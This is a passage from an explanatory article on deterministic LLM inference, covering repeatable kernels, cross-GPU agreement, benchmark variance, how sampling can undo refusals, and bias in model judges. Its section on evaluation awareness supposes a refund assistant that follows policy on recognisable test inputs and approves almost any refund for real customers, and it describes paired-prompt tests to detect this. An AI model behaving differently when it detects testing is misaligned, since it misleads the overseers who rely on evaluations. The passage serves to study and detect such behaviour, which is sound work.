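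A fixed order of addition doesn't always require a single kernel. Qin and colleagues cite the developers of DeepSeek-V4, who wrote two attention kernels that suit different loads but add in the same order. The server can use whichever is faster without changing any bit of the output. This answers the objection about flexibility, but the objection about maintenance remains because somebody has to write both kernels and keep them in agreement.

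LLM-42, a system by Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, keeps the ordinary kernels and relies on two observations. First, a rounding difference rarely changes the next token, so most of the tokens a server generates quickly already match those a repeatable computation would have produced. Second, most kernels add in the same order whenever the batch size is the same, regardless of a token's position in the batch, so a check that always processes the same number of tokens gives repeatable results.

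The server first reads the prompt in a repeatable way, without mixing it arbitrarily with other users' prompts. Then it generates some tokens at full speed, in batches of any size. Next it checks these tokens by running the model again over a fixed number of them at once, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. Checking takes much less time per token than generation because the tokens already exist and the GPU can process them in parallel.

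Suppose an answer begins "Your order", and fast generation continues with "has", "shipped" and "today". If the check produces the same three words, the server keeps them. If the check produces "has" and then "arrived", the server keeps "has", replaces "shipped" with "arrived", discards "today" and resumes generating after "arrived". In both cases it overwrites the KV cache with the values from the check, since the values from fast generation may contain different rounding errors even when the words match. The user sees only text that has passed the check. Each check yields at least one new token, so the server can't get stuck.

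Checking longer stretches of tokens uses the GPU more efficiently but wastes more work after a mismatch. With live traffic, the server had to recompute 6.81% of tokens when it checked stretches of 32 and 46.41% when it checked stretches of 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests together, such as 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

In the test where one of eleven requests required determinism, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, close to the ordinary rate of 931. The slowdown grows with the share of requests that need determinism. Gond and colleagues also ran eight workloads in which all requests were available from the start. On these, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24 to 36%. Even when every request needed determinism, LLM-42 was faster than this mode on seven workloads and 6% slower on the other. It recomputed at most 10.97% of tokens,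 and none on one workload.

Response times show the same pattern. At 12 requests per second, the median response time was 2.15 seconds on an ordinary server and 4.64 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode. LLM-42's median was 2.21 seconds when 2% of requests were deterministic. But when all requests were deterministic and the load was light, LLM-42 was slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. These tests used a pre-release of the first SGLang version with a deterministic mode, so results with a current version may differ.

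LLM-42 can't reuse cached values from one turn of a conversation in the next. It adds numbers in one order when it processes input and in another when it generates text, so the values stored while generating an answer may not match those computed by processing that answer as input. An agent that appends a short tool result to a long history at every step would therefore have to process the whole history each time. LLM-42's check also briefly pauses every request on the server, including those that don't need determinism.

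### Tests of existing deterministic modes

A batch-invariant kernel can't make a server deterministic if the rest of the engine gives it different inputs or switches kernels when conditions change. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two sets of attention kernels. As in their tests of the default modes, they varied the batch, how the server split the prompt, whether it generated or reread the text, and how it used the cache.

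On Llama 3.1 8B, both versions of vLLM's mode matched on all 784 comparisons, and so did SGLang's mode with FlashAttention 3. With Triton kernels, SGLang's mode matched on all 386 comparisons that changed the batch or split the prompt differently, and on 13 of 14 that changed how the cache was used. But it matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating text and processing the same text as input.

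On Gemma 3 4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every category. The table shows how many pairs of logits matched in every bit.

| What changed between the two computations | vLLM, FlashAttention 3 | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FlashAttention 3 | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch (296 pairs) | 193 | 242 | 206 | 256 |
| How the server split the prompt (90 pairs) | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
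| Generating tokens one by one, or rereading them together (384 pairs) | 5 | 192 | 5 | 3 |
| Taking part of the prompt from the cache (14 pairs) | 11 | 13 | 10 | 9 |

Qin and colleagues found the causes of some of these mismatches. In some of Gemma's layers, each token can use only the most recent part of the text. FlashAttention 3 checks the longest text in the batch to decide whether to enforce this limit, and the decision also changes how it divides its work. A long prompt from one user can therefore change the last digits of another user's logits. SGLang's Triton version uses different algorithms for reading and generating text, so the two round differently.

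A mismatch is not necessarily a bug, since the developer may have intended the mode to handle only changes in the batch. The tests were also deliberately severe. They used prompts of random tokens, with lengths close to the points at which an engine changes its behaviour, so ordinary traffic may produce fewer mismatches. Still, a user who tested one of these modes on Llama and then switched to Gemma would have lost the guarantee without changing any determinism setting.

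### Vosti: an engine with proofs

Qin and colleagues built their own engine, Vosti, to meet the full definition of deterministic inference. Vosti selects its kernels and tile sizes at startup based on the model and hardware, and never changes them in response to load. It will not run if it has no approved setting for an operation, and it does not try alternatives.

The cache follows similarly strict rules. Like other engines, Vosti uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a text, to find stored values it might reuse. Two different texts can occasionally have the same hash, so Vosti also compares the tokens and their position in the text. It never reuses values in the step that computes them.

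Two proofs support the design. The proof for the engine shows that each value in the cache always equals the value that the model would compute from scratch for the same text. This holds at the start because the cache is empty. If it holds before a step, the kernels receive correct stored values, so the new values they add to the cache are correct too. It therefore holds after every step, and whenever a request produces a token,

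$$\text{logits} = \text{Forward}(W, h).$$

$W$ is the configuration, $h$ is the request's text so far, and $\text{Forward}$ is a computation with an empty cache. The right-hand side doesn't include other requests, the batch size or the cache state, so none of these can affect the logits.

This proof assumes that each kernel gives a request the same result in any batch. A separate program proves this by comparing two runs of each kernel, one with the request alone and one with the request in an arbitrary batch. It checks that both runs apply the same operations, in the same order, to equal inputs. In attention, one run may also process blocks of later tokens that the request isn't allowed to use. In that case, the program must show that these blocks leave the running sum unchanged to the last bit.

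The proof for the engine is nearly 65,000 lines long, covers about 14,000 lines of code, and can be checked by a computer in under a minute. Users still have to trust the compiler that turns the kernels into GPU instructions, the GPU itself, the program that checks the kernels, and the link between the two proofs. A compiler fault that changed the order of addition could break determinism without contradicting either proof. The proof for attention also assumes that certain values never become infinite or undefined, which Vosti doesn't check while it runs.

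Vosti had no mismatches in 5,488 comparisons, the same 784 on each of seven Llama and Gemma models. These results make a common fault in the compiler or hardware less likely, but they don't prove that both behave as assumed.

Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but processed prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang. Qin and colleagues also simulated four long working sessions with an assistant, in which generation took most of the time. Vosti finished them 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic modes and the default modes of both engines. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models.

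### Agreement between types of GPU

Different types of GPU usually add numbers in different orders because NVIDIA's library selects different kernels for them. Their tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices fastest, also round intermediate results in undocumented ways that vary between generations. A program that fixes the order of addition on one type of GPU can therefore still produce different bits on another.

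One remedy is to make the rounding errors smaller. LayerCast, an earlier method, stores the model's weights in a 16-bit format but computes in a 32-bit format with more digits. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain why this can make differences rare but not eliminate them. Let $g$ be the gap between the two highest logits. A change of GPU shifts this gap by a small amount $\Delta$, and greedy decoding can pick a different token only if the shift is larger than the gap. For small gaps, they found that

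$$P(g \le x) \approx \rho x,$$

with $\rho$ between 0.06 and 0.17, depending on the model. Rounding errors that are ten times smaller therefore produce about ten times fewer changed tokens, but never zero.

As a rough example, if $\rho = 0.1$, about 0.63% of tokens have a gap small enough to be at risk in ordinary 16-bit computation, where the typical shift between GPUs was 0.063. Half of the shifts widen the gap, so only about 0.3% of tokens change. A 300-token answer then has about a 60% chance of diverging. With LayerCast, the typical shift between two of the GPU types was 0.000018, so the chance is about 0.03%.

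ReproFuse, the system that Cooper and colleagues propose, makes the order of addition depend only on the size of the matrices. It avoids tensor cores and uses the GPU's general-purpose circuits, which follow the public IEEE 754 standard for 32-bit arithmetic. It also does no autotuning, the common practice of timing several kernel settings and keeping the fastest. In a test of nine matrix sizes on three types of GPU, autotuning produced the same setting on all three types for only three sizes. Repeating autotuning on the same GPU changed the setting for one of the nine sizes.

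The method assumes that each GPU implements the standard correctly. It applies only to the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Attention, normalisation and sampling still use ordinary kernels that may differ between GPUs.

The linear layers gave identical bits on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven test cases. Cooper and colleagues then ran three models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. In ordinary 16-bit computation, the text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. LayerCast reduced this to at most 0.51%, and ReproFuse reduced it to zero in eleven of the twelve model-benchmark combinations. In the twelfth, the attention kernel on the H100 caused the text of one GSM8K answer to differ, but the final result was the same.

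The texts agreed more often than the underlying logits did. The gap between the top two logits was identical to the last bit at 98.4% of positions on the A100 and the L40S, but at only 9.6% when those GPUs were compared with the H100. ReproFuse therefore doesn't yet make the whole model bitwise reproducible across GPU types. An auditor would rarely notice the remaining differences without comparing logits as well as texts.

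ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. That is not a comparison with ordinary inference, which can use tensor cores.

The experiment also shows how easily a tester can mistake the effect of a changed input for an effect of the hardware. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date, so when a series of runs continued past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts. This raised the share of differing answers by up to 37.6 percentage points, until Cooper and colleagues used a fixed date.

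### Agreement between implementations

Two programs that implement the same operation on the same GPU can also give different results. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) studies a case where a small change to the model removes the difference. The case involves INT8 quantization, a common way to make models smaller and faster by storing numbers as integers from −128 to 127. Each group of integers has a scale, a factor that converts them back to approximately their original values.

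Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the sum as long as the total fits in the integer type. In Chen's models each product is at most $128 \times 127 = 16{,}256$. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of up to 132,104 such products, far more than these models need. The kernels can therefore differ only in the last step, when they multiply the sum by two scales and round the result.

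Suppose the three-digit machine from earlier has to multiply an integer sum of 789 by two scales, 0.37 and 0.71. One kernel multiplies 789 by 0.37, rounds to 292, multiplies by 0.71 and gets 207. Another multiplies the two scales first, rounds to 0.263, multiplies by 789 and gets 208. If the scales were 0.1 and 0.01, both kernels would get 0.789, because multiplying by a power of ten only moves the decimal point. Powers of two have the same property on computers, which work in binary.

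Chen rounded each weight scale to the nearest power of two and compared the two INT8 kernels that vLLM can use, CUTLASS and Triton. With the original scales, the kernels' outputs matched to the last bit on 8 of 196 layers in a small Qwen3 model and on 10 of 252 in a larger one. With the rounded scales, they matched on every layer. At three model sizes, the kernels also produced identical text for all eight test prompts, compared with none before rounding. Rounding changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by between −0.28% and +0.48%.

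The method works only if the sums never overflow and the results never become so small that the number format loses digits. Developers also have to recompute the stored integers to fit the new scales. In an earlier experiment, Chen changed the scales but kept the old integers, and perplexity rose by 157%. The evidence covers one family of models and one pair of kernels on one type of GPU. Everything outside the quantized layers still ran on the same software, so the result doesn't show that two entirely different engines would agree. To make them agree, developers would have to control every rounding step, as in integer models built for cryptographic proofs.

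Chen also tested whether a check that allows small differences could detect faulty kernels. The test introduced five rounding faults and allowed results to differ by one step, the gap between neighbouring numbers in the output format. Four of the five faults passed every check, even when they affected every output, because each changed a result by at most one step, which is also the most that two legitimate kernels differ. With power-of-two scales, kernels have to agree exactly, and the check then caught one of the faults, a kernel that always rounded towards zero. At least two of the other faults have no effect with power-of-two scales, because rounding a scale or an intermediate result too early no longer changes the final number.

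### What a passed test shows

Most of the evidence for these systems consists of repeated runs without a mismatch. Suppose a fraction $p$ of runs would give a different result. The chance that $n$ independent runs all match is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest mismatch rate that the test leaves plausible, with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

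The 1,000 identical answers that Thinking Machines obtained put the upper limit on the rate of differing answers at about 0.3%. A service that answered a million such requests could still give a different answer to about 3,000 of them. If many of the 1,000 requests ran in the same batches, they were not fully independent, and the test is weaker evidence than this limit suggests.

Small tests can miss much higher mismatch rates. LMSYS ran 50 trials of each test in deterministic mode and found only one distinct output in each, which is consistent with a mismatch rate of up to about 6%. Chen's eight matching prompts, on their own, would be consistent with a rate of up to 31%. Chen's stronger evidence is that every layer agreed and that the arithmetic explains why.

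The limit also applies only to the conditions that the test sampled. On Llama, SGLang's Triton version matched in all 386 comparisons that changed the batch or how the prompt was split. Treated as random samples, these would put the mismatch rate below 0.8%. But on the same model, 381 of 384 comparisons failed when the server reprocessed text it had generated, which more tests with different batches would not have revealed.

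The formula doesn't strictly apply to Vosti's 5,488 matches either, because Qin and colleagues chose the cases rather than drawing them at random. Difficult cases are better for finding faults, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. A proof covers untested cases too, provided its assumptions hold.

### Exact agreement in reinforcement learning

Bitwise reproducibility is useful in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its good answers so that similar ones become more likely. Developers usually use one program, a sampler such as vLLM, to generate the answers quickly and another, a trainer, to adjust the model's weights.

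Many training methods assume that the answers come from exactly the model being trained. But the sampler, which generates the answers, and the trainer round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens even with the same weights. A common correction, importance weighting, multiplies each token's influence by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the trainer gives it 0.22, the token counts 1.1 times as much.

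Thinking Machines compared three training runs on mathematics problems. In the first, without the correction, the reward collapsed partway through, at around the same time as the sampler's and trainer's probabilities moved sharply apart. In the second, with the correction, training went smoothly, although a small difference between the probabilities remained. In the third, the sampler and trainer agreed to the last bit throughout, and training went smoothly without the correction.

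Exact agreement removed a cause of failure in this experiment, but importance weighting also prevented the collapse, with less engineering work. The experiment had only one run of each kind, so it can't show which method generally trains better models. Exact agreement also makes faults easier to find, because any difference between the sampler and the trainer must then come from a software mistake rather than ordinary rounding.

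Deterministic sampling also lets developers repeat a whole training run. LMSYS combined it with a deterministic trainer and obtained identical curves from two separate runs on Qwen3-8B. A developer who changes one setting and sees a different curve can then attribute the difference to that setting.

Developers of newer systems also try to keep the trainer's results close to the sampler's. In July 2026 LMSYS (2026) described Miles, a training framework that uses custom kernels and routing replay. Routing replay makes the trainer send each token to the same experts as the sampler did. LMSYS calls the result train–inference consistency, which need not mean identical bits.

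## Does a repeatable test score tell us how a model will behave?

If a test score is repeatable, running the same test again under the same conditions will produce the same score. The test can predict how a model will behave in use only if it also measures the right thing, contains enough questions and resembles the way people use the model. For example, a scale that always reads two kilos too high is repeatable, but weighing yourself again won't reveal the error.

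### Repeatability and accuracy

Statisticians split the average squared error of a measurement into two parts:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the error that remains after averaging many measurements, and variance describes how much the measurements scatter. The faulty scale has a bias of 2 kg and no scatter, so its mean squared error is 4. A second scale has no bias, but its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. Its mean squared error is 0.25, so it is more accurate even though it rarely shows the same weight twice. Averaging 25 readings reduces the second scale's scatter to 0.1 kg but leaves the faulty scale's error at 2 kg.

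Determinism removes the variance between re-runs but not the bias. For example, the small DeepSeek model scored 61.87% on GSM8K with Ollama on all twelve seeds, but two settings the tester had not chosen lowered that score. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama penalizes repetition by default, making tokens less likely if they have already appeared. This hurts a model that has to write out its reasoning, and turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. Ollama also added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.35 points. Re-running the test would not have revealed either setting.

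### Sampling error

The questions in a benchmark usually stand in for a much larger set that the testers could have asked. Suppose a model answers 142 of 200 questions correctly under greedy decoding, a score of 71%. If the 200 are a random selection from the larger set, the standard error, roughly the typical distance between this score and the score on the full set, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.71 \times 0.29}{200}} \approx 0.032,$$

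or 3.2 percentage points. The score on the full set could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 77%. On a deterministic system, a second run gives 142 correct answers again, and so does the thousandth. The range stays the same because no run adds a question. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 2,060 questions.

Random sampling with several answers per question helps a little. With $n$ questions and $k$ answers to each, the standard error is

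$$\sqrt{\frac{V_q + V_s/k}{n}},$$

where $V_q$ measures how much the chance of a correct answer differs between questions, and $V_s$ how much the result varies between answers to the same question. Suppose the model always gets 110 of the 200 questions right, always fails 26 and gets the other 64 right half the time. Its average is again 71%, with $V_q \approx 0.126$ and $V_s = 0.08$. One answer per question gives a standard error of 3.2 points and ten answers give 2.6. It can never fall below 2.5 without more questions.

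A deterministic greedy run gives the same right or wrong answer to each of the 64 uncertain questions every time it is repeated. A different GPU or batch size might change some of these results. If rounding made each result as random as a coin toss, the score would vary between set-ups with a standard deviation of two points. Fixing the numerics selects one of these possible scores, and there is no reason to expect it to be the most accurate.

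The same uncertainty affects comparisons. Suppose a second model scores 74% on the same questions. It alone is right on 18 of them, and the first model alone is right on 12. If the models were equally good, a split of those 30 questions at least this uneven would happen about 36% of the time. Readers need each model's result on each question to do this calculation, and Pape and colleagues recommend publishing those results.

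### How hardware changes benchmark scores

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced LayerCast in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much rounding changes benchmark scores. They tested two reasoning models and two non-reasoning models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. They used greedy decoding in twelve set-ups, covering every combination of GPU type (A100 or L40S), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated the tests in several number formats, including 16-bit BF16 and 32-bit FP32.

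The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from a mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
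| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups must be larger. Cooper and colleagues cite the result as accuracy varying by up to 9%, and the study's own summary uses similar words. Even on the six A100 set-ups, where the standard deviation was only 5.4 points, the first model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, or 36.7% to 53.3%. The small test exaggerates the effect, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in how GPU type, GPU count or batch size affected the stability of accuracy.

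With 32-bit arithmetic, the first model solved 13 problems, or 43.3%, on every set-up. This score is repeatable but may not be the model's true score, because the model did better with random sampling. At a temperature of 0.7, with 64 answers to each problem, it averaged between 53.4% and 55.6% on the six A100 set-ups.

The gap of about 11 points could be partly luck, since the test has only 30 problems. But the model also scored lower with greedy decoding on MATH500, at 86.6 to 87.0% compared with 90.6 to 90.9% with sampling, both in 32-bit arithmetic. This is probably because greedy decoding can make some reasoning models repeat themselves, and Pape and colleagues name this model as an example. The greedy score is therefore stable, but it probably underestimates how well the model does with sampling.

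Averaging also made the score more stable without any special arithmetic. In BF16 on the A100 set-ups, the standard deviation on AIME'24 fell from 5.4 points for one greedy run to 0.37 for the average of 64 sampled runs, though averaging takes far more computation. Yuan and colleagues recommend several sampled runs with error bars when there is enough computing power, and 32-bit arithmetic when reporting a single greedy run.

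Work from 2026 supports the idea that fixing the numerics makes scores repeatable but not more accurate. Cooper and colleagues compared LayerCast with their own system, ReproFuse. Qwen3-4B scored 93.93% on GSM8K and 87.2% on MATH500 under both systems, and Llama 3.2 3B's scores differed between them by one or two problems per benchmark.

An arbitrary rule for choosing between tied tokens can change a test score. When two tokens have exactly the same logit, PyTorch picks the one with the lower vocabulary number, while the LMDeploy engine has no fixed rule. When Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy to follow PyTorch's rule, the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA fell by 3.54 points, or seven questions. PyTorch's rule makes the choice repeatable, but a token's number has nothing to do with whether it leads to a correct answer.

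### Greedy tests and sampled use

Many developers test with greedy decoding because they want repeatable results, and then serve the model with random sampling. The refund assistant from earlier always looks up the order under greedy decoding, so a greedy test never shows a refusal. At a temperature of 1, it would refuse 1.9% of the time, or about 19 times if 1,000 customers sent the same message.

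The same gap can hide harmful replies. Suppose a prompt has a 1% chance of producing a harmful reply each time the model samples an answer. Greedy decoding may never produce one, however often a tester repeats the test. The chance of seeing at least one in 300 independent samples is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how often sampling undoes a refusal. They gave seven open models 2,650 prompts, first with greedy decoding and then with ten random samples at each of several temperatures. At a temperature of 2.0, the models gave at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. These figures overstate the danger in ordinary use, because 2.0 is a very high temperature and some of the prompts were harmless ones that a model should answer.

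Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models at more ordinary temperatures. The models answered 876 harmful requests with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model judged whether each reply refused, partly complied or fully complied. The twenty replies to a request received differing verdicts for 18 to 28% of requests, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict differed between seeds on 5.1% of requests at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1.

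Sampling did not make the models more harmful on average. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%, although Larsen suggests that some replies may just have been less coherent. The unstable verdicts were concentrated in requests where the right answer is debatable. On Llama, 89.3% of the copyright-related requests were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 replies got the same verdict), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. A greedy test can therefore reflect a model's average behaviour reasonably well and still miss what the model sometimes does on a particular prompt.

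Larsen concludes that one reply per prompt is enough under greedy decoding, where the verdict from one reply matched the verdict from several 98.7% of the time, and recommends more replies at higher temperatures. These sample sizes are sensible for finding a model's usual response but too small for detecting rare harm. A prompt that produces a harmful reply once in a hundred tries would almost always count as a refusal.

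Developers can also narrow the gap between greedy tests and real use by changing how they serve the model. Howard and colleagues propose a method in which the server starts a greedy answer and checks whether it begins like a refusal. If it does, the server returns the greedy answer; otherwise, it discards that answer and samples as usual. At a temperature of 2.0, this increased the share of greedy refusals that users would also see from 91.9% to 98.3%. A greedy test is then a better guide to refusals in real use, but replies to prompts that the model does answer vary as before.

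Even 300 samples per prompt can miss behaviour that matters when a model answers millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate such risks from a small test. For each test query, the method uses the probability that the model will show the unwanted behaviour, and it extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities. A test with 1,000 queries can give a forecast for 100,000 queries, but the forecast can depend heavily on which queries the test contains. A single greedy answer would not supply the probabilities, because it shows only whether the behaviour occurred.

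### Repeatable sampling

Testers don't have to choose between repeatable results and a realistic picture of the model, because a deterministic system can still sample at random if the seeds are fixed. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), by contrast, argues against deterministic inference and for valuing the variability of a model's answers.

A tester can run a prompt with seeds 1 to 300 on a deterministic server and publish the seeds. If seed 217 produces a harmful reply, the developer can reproduce it exactly, change the model and try again. This gives the tester both a realistic sample and a repeatable test. The seeds must all be different, because running the same seed 300 times would produce the same reply each time.

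The list of seeds is still only a sample. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply, there is a 5% chance that none of the 300 seeds produces one, and then every re-run will miss it too. Someone who wants a good result could also try many lists and publish the best. Choosing the seeds before the test, or letting an outsider choose them, prevents this. The method also needs a deterministic server, and none of the commercial services Suzuki tested would qualify.

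### Prompt wording and hidden dates

Testers usually word each question in one way, while users phrase things as they like. Details that should make no difference often change a model's answers, and rerunning a deterministic test reproduces whatever effect the tester's version has.

Many chat systems insert the current date into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's message. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether that date affects scores. They ran nine models on six datasets with every date in 2024, changing nothing else, and used questions whose answers don't depend on the date. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy on the best and worst dates differed by 2.5 points on average and by 6.1 points at most. On GSM8K, where models write out their reasoning, the average difference was 7.75 points and the largest was 14.4. The top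 two models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, swapped places between two consecutive dates.

These figures compare the extremes of a whole year, so two ordinary days would usually differ by less. To compare the date's effect with other influences, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU and divided the standard deviation of its accuracy by its average accuracy.

| What changed | Variation in accuracy |
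|---|---|
| Date | 0.78% |
| Wording of the system prompt | 0.78% |
| Order of the answer options | 0.75% |
| Batch size | 0.61% |
| Number format | 0.52% |
| Type of GPU | 0.48% |

They conclude that the date matters more than batch size or hardware. The margin is modest, and the comparison covers only one model on a multiple-choice test. Hardware had a much larger effect on long reasoning in the LayerCast study, so the order may be different for tasks like that. Still, a tester who makes the numerics exact but keeps one arbitrary wording has dealt with only one source of variation.

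A repeatable score can mislead a careful tester. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.1 twice a day for a week in December 2025, at temperature 0 and with reasoning turned off. The two runs on any given day gave the same score on each of three datasets, but the GPQA score varied by up to 4% between days. OpenAI may have changed something that week, but whatever the cause, a tester who repeated the test on a single day would have called it perfectly repeatable.

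No date was consistently better, and one that raised one model's accuracy was about as likely to lower another's. The study recommends removing the date from the prompt, or fixing it and reporting which date was used. Either option makes scores repeatable, but each score is still only one of many possible results. Real users arrive on different days and write in different styles, so an average over several dates and wordings would better predict what they will experience.

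### Bias in model judges

When another model marks the answers, its mistakes become part of the score. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, but the judge marks a quarter of the harmful replies as refusals. The reported refusal rate will be 85%. A deterministic judge will produce that figure every time it marks the same replies, and adding more requests will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

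Larsen used two judges to mark replies from Llama 3.1 8B. A larger Llama model counted 83.1% as refusals, and Claude 3.5 Haiku counted 79.3%. Across the two models that both judges marked, they agreed on 89.1% of verdicts, but most replies were refusals, so two judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.62.

Wherever the judges disagree, at least one is wrong. The Llama judge may have been lenient towards a model from its own family, or Claude may have been too strict, and the comparison doesn't show which. Rerunning either judge would only reproduce its own figure.

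The judges also added some random variation. At temperature 0, the verdict on 81 requests to Qwen 2.5 changed between seeds, and for at least nine of them the judge alone caused the change. Determinism would remove this variation, but not a judge's consistent preference.

Howard and colleagues used three judges and took the majority verdict, which corrects a mistake that only one judge makes. If all three misclassify the same kind of reply, the majority verdict will be wrong too. To find such errors, people have to grade a random sample of replies and compare their verdicts with the judges'.

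### Evaluation awareness

Even with a perfect judge and thousands of samples, a test measures only how a model behaves on the test's own inputs. A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, can respond differently to each and still be fully deterministic, because the inputs are different.

Suppose every test of the refund assistant uses the order number 12345 and a customer called Test Customer. The model might follow the refund policy strictly on these orders and approve almost any refund for real customers. The test would give the same reassuring result each time. Training could produce this behavior by rewarding careful answers to prompts that looked like tests, even if the model had no intent to deceive.

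The experiment with dates makes this more plausible because it shows that a single irrelevant line can change a model's answers. But it is not evidence that models recognise tests, because the effect of a date looked random and evaluation awareness would push behaviour in a consistent direction.

Determinism makes it easier to investigate whether a model behaves differently when it sees signs of testing. A tester can take requests from real use, copy each one, add a sign of testing to the copy, such as the name "Test Customer", and run both versions with the same seed and configuration. On a deterministic system, any difference in the answers must come from the added text. One pair proves little, because any edit can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. The tester needs many pairs, and a second set of copies with a neutral edit, such as a different customer name,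 for comparison.

If the model is stricter about refunds after the first kind of edit than after the second, it is probably treating tests differently. If the two kinds have the same effect, the model may still be reacting to something the tester didn't think to change.

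## Does determinism make a model safe?

A deterministic model can still be unsafe, because it may give the same harmful answer every time. But determinism makes a model easier to test and repair, and for a system with few possible inputs it can be part of a proof of safety.

### How determinism helps testers

If the refund assistant samples at random, a tester has to send each prompt many times to find occasional harmful replies. A deterministic assistant needs only one test per prompt, as long as the configuration stays the same.

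Determinism also lets engineers reproduce faults. If a deterministic assistant wrongly approves a refund, an engineer can reproduce the mistake by sending the same prompt again, then check whether a change prevents it. On an ordinary server, the same prompt may not reproduce the mistake, because the output may depend on the load or on what the cache held at the time. Qin and colleagues give the ability to reproduce faults as one reason for making inference deterministic.

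Determinism also makes it easier to spot regressions, which are unwanted changes after an update. A team might store the assistant's replies to 10,000 prompts and rerun the prompts after moving to new serving software. If the move should not affect the replies, even one changed reply is a warning. With random sampling and no fixed seeds, the team would need statistics to tell a real change from the usual variation. The comparison is less useful after retraining, which changes most replies, for better or worse.

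If a deterministic system is simple enough, testing every input once can prove how it will behave. For example, a refund rule might read only the amount and the age of the order. With amounts from 0 to 1,000 dollars in whole cents and ages from 0 to 364 days, there are about 36.5 million cases, which an ordinary computer can check quickly. If the rule is deterministic and none of these cases breaks the company's policy, the rule will never break the policy on these inputs. Both conditions are necessary, because a nondeterministic rule could later fail a case it had passed, and an incomplete test could miss a case that fails every time.

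### One run or two

A single run can show that a system is unsafe, but it takes two runs to show that a system is not deterministic. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, make this difference precise. They describe a run as a trace, the sequence of states that the system passes through, and a system as the set $T$ of all its possible traces. A trace property $P$ is a set of acceptable traces, and the system satisfies it if all its traces are acceptable:

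$$T \subseteq P.$$

A safety property is a trace property that rules out some bad event. An observer must be able to recognise the event after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it. One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples is that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. For the refund assistant, a safety property could be that it never approves a refund of 50 dollars or more without asking a human. A single trace in which it approves 80 dollars without asking violates this property.

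That trace is perfectly compatible with determinism. To show that the assistant is not deterministic, someone would have to find another trace with the same input and a different result. Clarkson and Schneider write the requirement that a system look deterministic to a user as

$$\forall t, t' \in T:\quad t[0] =_L t'[0] \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx_L t'.$$

In words, if two traces start in states that look the same to the user, they must continue to look the same. This condition applies to the whole set of traces, so it is what Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty. Qin and colleagues' definition of deterministic inference also compares two executions, so it has the same form.

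A tester can check determinism without knowing what a good answer looks like, by running the system twice on the same input and comparing the outputs. A safety test needs only one run per input on a deterministic system, but it needs a criterion for what counts as bad, which comparing two outputs doesn't provide.

Four small refund systems show that determinism and safety can each occur without the other. The safety requirement is again that the system never approves a refund of 50 dollars or more without a human.

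| What the system does | Deterministic? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Approves refunds under 50 dollars and sends the rest to a human | Yes | Yes |
| Approves every refund | Yes | No |
| Tosses a coin to approve refunds under 50 dollars or send them to a human, and always sends the rest to a human | No | Yes |
| Tosses a coin to approve any refund or send it to a human | No | No |

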